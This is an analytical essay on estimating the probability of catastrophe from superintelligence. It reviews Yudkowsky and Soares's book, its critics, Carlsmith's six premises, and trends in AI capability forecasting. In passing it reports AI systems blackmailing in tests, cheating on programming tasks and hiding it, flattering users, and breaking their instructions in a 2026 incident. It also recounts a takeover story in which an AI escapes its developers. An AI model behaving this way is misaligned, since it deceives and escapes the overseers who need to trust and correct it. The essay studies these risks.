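| Melting ice | Nearly all arrangements of the molecules are liquid | Statistical physics, which experiments have confirmed | A tested way of assigning probabilities to an AI's goals |
| Purple whales | The outcome is narrow and nobody is aiming for it | Knowledge of whales and of what people want | The absence of steering, since developers are aiming for safe AI |
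| Stronger chess player | A skilled player is trying to win | Fixed rules and a long record of games | A known goal and a record of contests with superintelligence |

Let *S* mean that someone builds superintelligence by present methods, *F* that its goals are fatal to people if it gets its way, and *W* that it does get its way. Then

$$P(\text{doom} \mid S) = P(F \mid S) \times P(W \mid F, S)$$

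If each factor has a probability of 90%, their product is 81%. That is an appalling risk, but people are far more confident that ice will melt. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once gave the journalist Kevin Roose a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If superintelligence is the only route to that death, both factors would have to be around 99.75% or higher. Kraus doubts that anyone knows enough about either factor to be that sure.

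The book contains other easy calls. Quirk searched for the phrase and found, among others, the predictions that chess programs would not throw away their queens and that superintelligence could predict how certain proteins fold. These look good in hindsight, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose them knowing the outcomes, so the examples don't show how often easy-looking calls succeed. The book also includes a failure, which they offer as a reason for hope. Anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed in 1972, but she survived.

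### Are survivable goals really so rare?

Saying that most goals are fatal requires some way of counting goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) provides one by defining a "randomly generated" goal. Each possible outcome is randomly assigned a value between 0 and 1, and swapping the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities. This is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance of what an agent wants, but it would describe a real AI only if we could infer nothing about its goals from its training.

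*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, argues that nobody can say what a random AI would want without describing the process that produces it. It illustrates this with a puzzle about a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. An equilateral triangle sits inside the circle with its corners on the edge, and the puzzle is to find the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle. The chance is 1/3 if the chord is drawn by picking its two endpoints at random, 1/2 by picking a point along a radius, and 1/4 by picking the chord's midpoint.

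One reader replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting that didn't build in a preference for them. That is probably true. The author answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily. Nobody yet knows whether training can produce AI systems that don't kill people as easily as evolution produces legs.

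Neural networks provide a better-tested example. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 AI Optimists essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, addresses the narrower worry that AIs will secretly scheme against their developers. It describes a network that researchers trained on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible ones. Practically none of the mathematical functions that get those 992 right get even half of the rest right. A counting argument would therefore imply that the network should fail on new problems, but it learned to add. Networks that fail in this way can exist, since researchers in other experiments deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though they lie close to the good ones.

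This is strong evidence against inferring "likely" from "most", but weaker evidence that training will give a superintelligence the right goals. Researchers could check the addition network on new problems of the same kind, but nobody can safely check what a superintelligence would do once it had the power to defeat everyone.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges thinks the 2025 book still depends on counting, citing its claim that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. Gyges compares this to the creationist calculation that a working protein could never form by chance, which ignores natural selection. Developers start with human writing and existing models and change them step by step, rather than drawing minds at random.

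But Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to distrust selection. Evolution favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced people who love ice cream and use birth control. *Book Review*, a sympathetic summary of their book that adds "probably" to the prediction in its title, explains the comparison. Training rewards behaviour that serves the developers' purpose, but the model may come to value something that only accompanied that purpose during training. Once the model has new options, pursuing what it values may no longer serve the developers' purpose.

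Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison with evolution. They founded Mechanize, an AI company that is trying to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They point out that evolution could only adjust genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly adjusts all of a network's internal numbers. They think it works more like upbringing, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. S.K. replies on LessWrong that societies have had much less success in teaching people to avoid extramarital sex. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. The comparison with evolution shows that selection can produce unintended goals, but not how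 often gradient descent will produce fatal ones.

A small error in an AI's goals would not necessarily be fatal either. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Instrumental convergence doesn't establish that an AI would want power that much. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds its own argument on instrumental convergence, concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its strength is not enough for a prediction.

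Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a model now well behind the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can understand what people would object to, an ability missing from early stories about disastrously literal machines. But the answer is poor evidence of what a model would do with real power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly statements reveal little about an AI that developers have trained to make them.

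### Would a superintelligence win?

The journalist Timothy Lee accepts much of the book, including that developers won't be able to make AI predictably follow human instructions or values. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, he says he thinks the weakest step in the argument is from intelligence to power, and that the comparison with chess makes this step look easier than it is. Chess players can see the whole board, the rules are simple, and both sides start with equal pieces, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and would know much less about their position than a chess player knows about an opponent's. Politicians stayed in charge of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, even though the physicists were cleverer.

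Lee also finds a tension within the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that evolution is too complex for anyone to predict its particular products, "no matter how clever you are". But they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. If no one can predict how some systems will behave, a superintelligence will also have to run experiments, which take time. The tension is real, but the two claims can both be true, because designing something that works doesn't require predicting everything about it. Engineers can build a reliable aeroplane without predicting the path of every eddy in the air, and an AI might design a working organism without predicting how evolution would have gone.

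A human can get about even odds against a chess program by playing the moves that another copy of it recommends. Lee expects people to defend themselves against a rogue AI similarly, with rival models that are nearly as capable. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those models on their side and that the AIs might cooperate with one another instead. Lee's defence therefore depends on at least some advanced AIs being reliably helpful, which is hard to reconcile with his agreement that nobody can make them predictably follow instructions. He could answer that a model that usually helps may be enough, provided that its failures don't coincide with those of the rogue AI.

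Kraus makes a similar case using the book's story, in which an AI called Sable escapes and takes over the world. At each step, Sable gets past an obstacle that people could have made harder. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could check who is ordering dangerous materials, and cheaper AIs could watch for signs of plotting. These precautions wouldn't guarantee safety against an AI much cleverer than its guards, but because people can take them, the outcome depends on what people do beforehand. Chess is different because a weaker player can't redesign the board before the game.

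Kraus's three unsettled questions are how hard alignment is, how likely a takeover would be to succeed, and what people do beforehand. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found this implausible. AI risk was a major public controversy by the autumn of 2026, so society is more alert than the story supposes, although alarm alone does not ensure safety.

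The forecast is conditional on present methods, so better preparation could also mean that it no longer applies. If researchers learn much more before anyone builds the kind of AI the book is about, the real outcome could be good even if the book is right about its own scenario. How much they can learn from weaker systems depends partly on whether AI becomes dangerous gradually or suddenly.

### Can anything count against the theory?

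Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that no observation could show the theory to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour by AIs, such as blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and excessive flattery of users, as a sign of alien drives, but they say good behaviour reveals little about a model's real motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* likewise criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book for supporting an extraordinary claim with thought experiments.

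The forecast would be proved false if someone built a superintelligence by present methods and everyone survived, but nobody can safely run that test in advance. One reader of the Mechanize essay answered that a logical argument can give good grounds for concern before the danger exists. It can, but only if its premises are true of real AI systems, and researchers can test some of those premises now. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out a method for examining safety arguments by applying it to this book. They conclude that where direct measurements are impossible, theoretical arguments must still be tied to evidence, and any simplification must be true enough for the decision at hand. By that standard, the chess comparison needs evidence that its differences from the real world don't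 matter.

Probability theory also limits how Yudkowsky and Soares can treat the evidence. Let *H* be their theory and *E* the observation that a model behaves well. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

If bad behaviour by a model would raise the probability of the theory, good behaviour must lower it, because the current probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. The reduction can be small, though. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance and expects a present-day model to behave well in a given test 90% of the time if the theory is true and 99% of the time if it is false. After one good result, the probability falls only to about 48%.

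Millions of people use these models every day, and their repeated results would lower it much further if each were independent evidence. S.K. explains that they may not be independent, because no current model could survive without people or take over the world. Even a model with fatal goals would gain nothing by trying now, so its good behaviour today would be little evidence of how it would act once it could succeed. The cookie comparison is weaker for the same reason. People trust their colleagues because of long experience with humans who had many chances to poison one another and almost never did, but no one has such experience with AIs that could get away with it.

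The two sides also disagree about what counts as alien. Barnett and colleagues argue that antisemitism, cheating and flattery are all human failings, so the book's examples support a theory of human drives. S.K. points to stranger behaviour, such as a version of GPT-4o that wrote obsessively about spirals and urged users to post about them. The distinction may matter less than both suggest because, as another reader of the Mechanize essay remarked, a superintelligent human could be very dangerous simply by being selfish.

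The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, eight months after the Mechanize essay, does little to decide between Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and that of Barnett and colleagues, because both allow for such an incident. The agents broke their instructions and hid their cheating, as an AI with goals of its own might, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. But the agents were trying to do well on a test, and Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure of its success, among the most plausible future risks.

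## How far should doubt about one's own reasoning move the estimate?

A reader who is convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, or by their critics, should still allow for an unnoticed mistake in the reasoning. Researchers use the term "model uncertainty" for doubt about whether the reasoning behind an estimate is right. This doubt is separate from the probability given in the estimate.

Let *w* be the trust someone places in an argument, P(in) the probability of catastrophe if the argument is right, and P(out) the probability if it is wrong. Then

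$$P = w \times P(\text{in}) + (1-w) \times P(\text{out})$$

A pessimist might put 70% trust in an argument that makes catastrophe 99% likely. How far the same 30% doubt lowers their overall estimate depends on P(out), the probability they give to catastrophe if the argument fails. If P(out) is 0.01, the estimate falls to about 0.70. If P(out) is 0.5, it falls to 0.84, and if P(out) is 0.9, it falls to 0.96.

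A sceptic might place the same 70% trust in reasoning that puts the chance of catastrophe at only 0.5%. If their P(out) is 10%, their overall estimate rises to 3.35%, more than six times the original figure. Doubt moves everyone toward their P(out), whether they start above or below it. Telling a pessimist to be humbler therefore achieves little until the two sides have discussed what P(out) should be, and neither total ignorance nor a favourite base rate can determine its value.

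*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this formula to examine reassurances that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the world. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is mild compared with the error rate in studies of hospital drug charts that the paper cites, where staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time.

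Doubt about one's own reasoning lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. Small doubts matter much less in the middle of the range, where they might turn 10% into 10.001%. Most p(doom) estimates are in that range, so only a large doubt will move them far.

### What if the pessimists are wrong?

After decades of engineering and checklists, flying is a default-success task, in which an airliner usually crashes only when several things go wrong at once. Writing an unfamiliar kind of program is a default-failure task. The program usually crashes on the first attempt, and fixing the first bug often reveals a second that would have crashed it anyway. Building rocket prototypes is also a default-failure task, and so is computer security, where a competent adversary is looking for whatever the designers missed.

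P(out), the probability of catastrophe if the pessimists' reasoning is mistaken, is low if keeping control of advanced AI is a task that succeeds by default, but stays high if it is one that fails by default. Defenders of high estimates compare AI with software security. If a head of security thinks the company's system is almost certainly insecure, being told that they don't fully understand it shouldn't reassure them, because a system that the people protecting it don't understand probably has holes they haven't found.

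One safety researcher has sketched, with illustrative numbers, how this reasoning might work for a p(doom) that covers AI takeover as well as extinction. The researcher's model of AI development gives 99%. The model is almost certainly wrong, but most surprises would make things worse, because any safety plan that relies on knowing what the first AGI will be like would then fail. Some surprises would help, such as governments regulating AI enough to delay AGI by ten years, or researchers getting much better at reading the internal workings of neural networks. Each helpful surprise is unlikely, but together they might lower the estimate by around ten percentage points, to about 90%. The researcher's own p(doom) is not above 90%.

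To reach 90% with the formula, someone who trusts the model 70% must put P(out) at about 0.69, and someone who trusts it only 10% must put P(out) at about 0.89. In the second case, nearly all of the 90% comes from worlds in which the model is wrong, so the estimate depends mostly on the comparison with software.

There is good reason to expect failures in AI development, but that isn't enough to expect a catastrophe. A programmer whose program crashes can try again, and most companies survive being hacked. The pessimist also needs to show that people won't recover from the first serious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares think they won't, but that claim is part of the argument, and P(out) is supposed to allow for the argument failing.

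The same researcher gives better advice, which is to be uncertain about something in particular. Not knowing what the first AGI will be able to do is a reason for more pessimism, because it makes the AGI harder to prepare for. Not knowing whether governments will agree to a long ban is a reason for less pessimism than being sure that they won't. Forecasters can estimate P(out) in the same way, by considering one possible mistake at a time. If the pessimists are wrong because AI systems never pursue goals of their own, there is very little risk of a takeover. If they are wrong about the order in which AI gains its abilities, the risk may hardly change.

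The researcher also argues that 90% isn't much harder to justify than 10%, given that the usual risk of extinction from a new technology is close to zero. This is fair for someone who began by thinking extinction almost impossible, but not if they began at one in a thousand. Starting from one in a thousand, evidence has to multiply the odds about 110-fold to reach 10% and then another 81-fold to reach 90%, so the second step is nearly as hard as the first. Starting from one in a million, the first step is about 110,000-fold and the second is still 81-fold.

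### Carlsmith's six premises

An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion requires every step to be true, and disjunctive if any one of several steps would be enough. The best-known conjunctive estimate of AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how having power would help them. He estimates the probability that such systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, drastically reducing the value of humanity's future, whether or not people go extinct.

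In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith breaks the route to existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Nate Soares gave his own estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the premises to a group of superforecasters, and Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

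| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
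| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% | about 69% |

Carlsmith is not confident in his 5% estimate. It moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and it ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises. He also regards the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, since AI could disempower people even if some of the six premises were false. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

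Multiplying only the first four rows gives the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster, which is about 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters are therefore nearly as worried as he is that AI will do enormous damage. But Carlsmith thinks there is a 40% chance that such a disaster would grow into permanent loss of control, whereas the superforecasters think people would almost always contain it. They disagree about whether success or failure is the default, and general advice about humility would not resolve that. They also differ on the sixth premise, though Carlsmith thinks that one is largely a question of ethics.

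He has moved his estimate only somewhat toward the superforecasters'. Their written arguments didn't change his mind much, and he isn't sure how much to defer to them on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven.

Other reviewers of the report were even further apart. David Thorstad, who doubts that instrumental convergence would lead an AI to take over, gave an estimate of about 0.00002%, or one in five million. Ord and colleagues worried about estimates this low. If there is even a 1% chance that Thorstad's reasoning is wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about one in ten thousand, or 500 times higher. That is still a small risk, but it shows that such a low estimate can't be accepted without allowing for errors in the reasoning behind it.

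### Does multiplying stages hide the risk?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of getting through the last two, compared with 25% by Silver's estimates. Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. He said people fall into it because they forget to adjust the probabilities of later stages to assume success in the earlier ones, overlook other ways of reaching the same result, and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

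Soares suspects that the same thing happened to Carlsmith. If someone gives a reasonable-sounding 50% to each of *n* steps, the product is 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% is between those figures.

Treating steps as independent can make an estimate far too low when the steps have a common cause. Suppose each of six steps has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all six come true is 1.6%. But suppose a single hidden fact, such as how competently governments and companies handle AI, makes every step either 90% likely or 10% likely, and the two cases are equally probable. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all six come true is now about 27%. Carlsmith did ask for conditional probabilities, which are the right remedy, but it is hard to imagine how much one would have learned by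 the time four alarming things had already happened. He told Soares that he was thinking of revising his fifth premise for this reason, since worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may also be the worlds where people lose control.

The Trump example is a single failure that Yudkowsky picked out after the fact. One reader who had taken part in a forecasting tournament recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Carlsmith points out that some claims really do require several things to be true, and that some of these deserve low odds, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery. In a discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things have to be true. He also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5%,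 but he had adjusted his numbers to be consistent, so this is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference.

The superforecasters provide a slightly better test. Their overall estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% you get by multiplying their median answers to the six premises. Some of that gap is arithmetic, because the median of many forecasters' products need not equal the product of their medians. But the gap is in the direction Soares would expect. A fivefold correction would raise Carlsmith's original 5% to about 25%, a large increase but still far below Soares's estimate.

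### Many ways to fail

Soares's deeper objection is that Carlsmith treats the wrong outcome as the conjunctive one. He thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Researchers have to solve alignment in time, the organisation that first builds AGI has to tell a real solution from a fake one, and no rival or government can wreck the attempt. Any one failure could be fatal, even if the others are prevented. Elsewhere he has put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

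He illustrates this with an argument for survival by 2070, using made-up numbers. In this argument, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%). These estimates seem no more extreme than Carlsmith's, but the chance of getting all three is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

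Carlsmith answers that the result depends on whether survival really requires all three. If people had even a 30% chance of surviving without one or more of them, the total would double:

$$0.225 + 0.775 \times 0.3 \approx 46\%$$

The 30% in this sum plays the same role as P(out). Soares's argument for ruin depends on survival being unlikely when a condition fails, and Carlsmith's product leaves out catastrophes that happen when one of his premises fails. Anyone who breaks an outcome into required steps will tend to underestimate its probability if they forget the ways it can happen without those steps.

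The number of AI developers strengthens Soares's case. If each of 20 developers had a 95% chance of never releasing a dangerous system, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that none of them ever released one would be about 36%. But one dangerous release need not be fatal if the other developers and their governments can contain it.

Soares doesn't think the routes to catastrophe are fully independent. He concedes that a humanity competent enough to solve one of these problems would probably solve several, which makes survival more likely than the product of the separate chances. He is pessimistic largely because he thinks humanity isn't that competent, and he cites the response to Covid. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful models to governments and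 trusted companies, which might prevent some disasters but could concentrate power dangerously. That supports Soares's view that few paths avoid catastrophe, but it also means that nobody can find the total risk by combining separate estimates for each route as if they were unrelated.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that long lists of routes to catastrophe have their own version of the multiple-stage fallacy. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If the true chance for each is 2%, the total is only 18%. Either figure can sound reasonable for a vaguely described danger, and people who call the case for doom disjunctive seldom write down a number for each route, so an overestimate is easy to miss.

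Real arguments usually mix the two structures. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, argues that AI could quickly outperform people at science for any of several reasons, such as its speed or mathematical ability, each sufficient on its own. That makes one step of the case for doom very solid, but more reasons to expect AI to excel at science don't strengthen the steps about its goals and people's defences.

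### Which arguments get heard?

The forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote in 2023 that estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy because he distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. Words like "goal" and "intelligence" may mean slightly different things at different steps, so that each step looks right even though the conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose an argument for doom has twelve inferences, each 95% reliable. If their errors are independent, the chance that all twelve hold, *w*, is about 54%. The p(doom) also depends on P(out), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, so treating *w* as the p(doom) is a common mistake. If the argument makes catastrophe 99% likely when it holds, the overall estimate is about 58% with P(out) at 0.1 and 76% with P(out) at 0.5. Sempere's first point is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly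 certain of doom, but a low estimate would also require a low P(out).

His second reason is about which arguments people discover and pass on. A small group of intelligent people has spent years developing the case that AI will be catastrophic, and no comparable group has worked as hard on the case against. Someone who surveys the arguments will find more and better ones for doom, perhaps only because more people looked for them. One reader replied that good arguments for a round Earth are also easier to find than good arguments for a flat one, and nobody takes this as a sign of bias. That is fair, but people have checked the Earth's shape in many other ways, whereas the case for AI doom still relies heavily on argument.

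Selection also affects who is left to judge an argument. *But have they engaged with the arguments?*, a post shared on LessWrong, considers people who stop listening to a series of arguments when they get fed up with one. If a case for doom has ten steps, and 80% of the remaining listeners accept each step for reasons unrelated to its truth, only about 11% will reach the end, all of them convinced. Anyone who defers to the people who have studied the whole argument will then find complete agreement, which is no evidence that the argument is sound. Real listeners do respond to the quality of an argument, so agreement among those who finish is some evidence, but weaker than it seems.

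Carlsmith has the same worry about himself, because the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who are heavily selected for being concerned about it. He says he tried, hazily, to allow for this in his numbers, so a reader who discounts his estimate for selection may be correcting for it twice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a survey in which experts' disagreements about p(doom) were partly correlated with how much they had encountered the main ideas in AI safety. This could be because the ideas persuade people who understand them, as pessimists can argue, or because people who find the ideas persuasive go on to read more about them, as sceptics can reply.

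Some selection effects work in the other direction. People who give up at the first implausible step often call the danger negligible without having heard the rest of the argument. And some of those who expect doom keep their most specific arguments to themselves, for fear that publishing them would help someone build a dangerous system. Sempere's point therefore justifies some discount for arguments that come through a community of worried people, but we can only guess how large the discount should be.

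The difficulty of studying AI risk may itself keep people worried. Since nobody can test forecasts about superintelligence as researchers test climate models, a fear that better evidence would have dispelled can persist. Someone might reasonably expect that if they could see the problem clearly, they would probably stop worrying. But that expectation is no reason to lower their estimate today. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that clarity would reduce their p(doom) to 1%, and a 10% chance that it would raise it to 91%. Then their p(doom) now should be

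$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.91 = 10\%$$

They can expect to be reassured and still be right to take a 10% risk seriously until they are.

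## How well have past forecasts of AI progress done?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but many forecasts of AI progress can be checked because their deadlines have passed. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, as well as the revenue of AI companies. In some famous earlier forecasts about driverless cars and jobs, forecasters expected change much too soon.

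Some forecasts are about aggregate measures, which combine performance on a lot of text or many tasks into one number and can follow a smooth curve for years. Others are about specific capabilities, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics contest.

### What scaling laws can predict

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Researchers then test them on text they haven't seen. The pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts that text:

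$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A scaling law relates the loss to *C*, the computing power used in training:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

The first term is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from small training runs and use them to predict the results of larger ones. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues published an early scaling law in which *b* was about 0.05. At that value, ten times the computing power reduces the removable loss by only about 11%. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can still be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

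"Strong" is a vague word, though, and the loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives losses for the company's models on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Nobody could have inferred from that change that the later model would solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

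Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative ones when the loss reaches about 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted at what loss the capabilities would appear.

Loss also doesn't reflect what developers do after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for successful answers, which can greatly improve its reasoning without improving its predictions of ordinary text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Someone who followed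 only OpenAI's loss during those years would have thought that progress had nearly stopped.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure in March 2025 that is easier to interpret. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took anywhere from a second to several hours. They gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

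$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in minutes.

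The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to be more precise. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

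METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months. Someone who extended that trend from March 2025 would have predicted

$$1\text{ hour} \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7\text{ hours}$$

for November 2026, about a quarter of the actual figure. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but the miss is large. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. It had not slowed by November.

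Critics dispute the horizon's meaning more than its growth. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative sample of people. He also notes that METR's tasks are scored automatically, seldom penalize mistakes and never involve working with others. METR has since tested models on more open-ended work. It asked them in one test to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

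Records of real work support the critics about the level of capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests that they succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. But their success rate was only 23% in March, so they are improving at real work as well as on tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between real work and METR's trend is widening, and that forecasts of imminent superintelligence wrongly rely on METR's trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have used the time horizon to forecast the complete automation of programming, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

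### The smooth trend bends

In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

This differs from what one would expect from a scaling law if computing power grows steadily. The removable loss would then shrink by the same percentage each year, so the yearly falls would get smaller. But scaling laws relate loss to computing power rather than time, so predicting when loss will reach a given level also requires forecasting how much companies will spend, how much their methods will improve and whether their training runs will work.

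The bend may have a fairly ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The similar losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 fit this account. Pachocki also attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI doing the research. If they are right, some of the recent speed comes from catching up, and extrapolating from it would overestimate future progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

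Other aggregate measures give conflicting evidence of a break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability stayed on trend, and METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Epoch AI's earlier comparison, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

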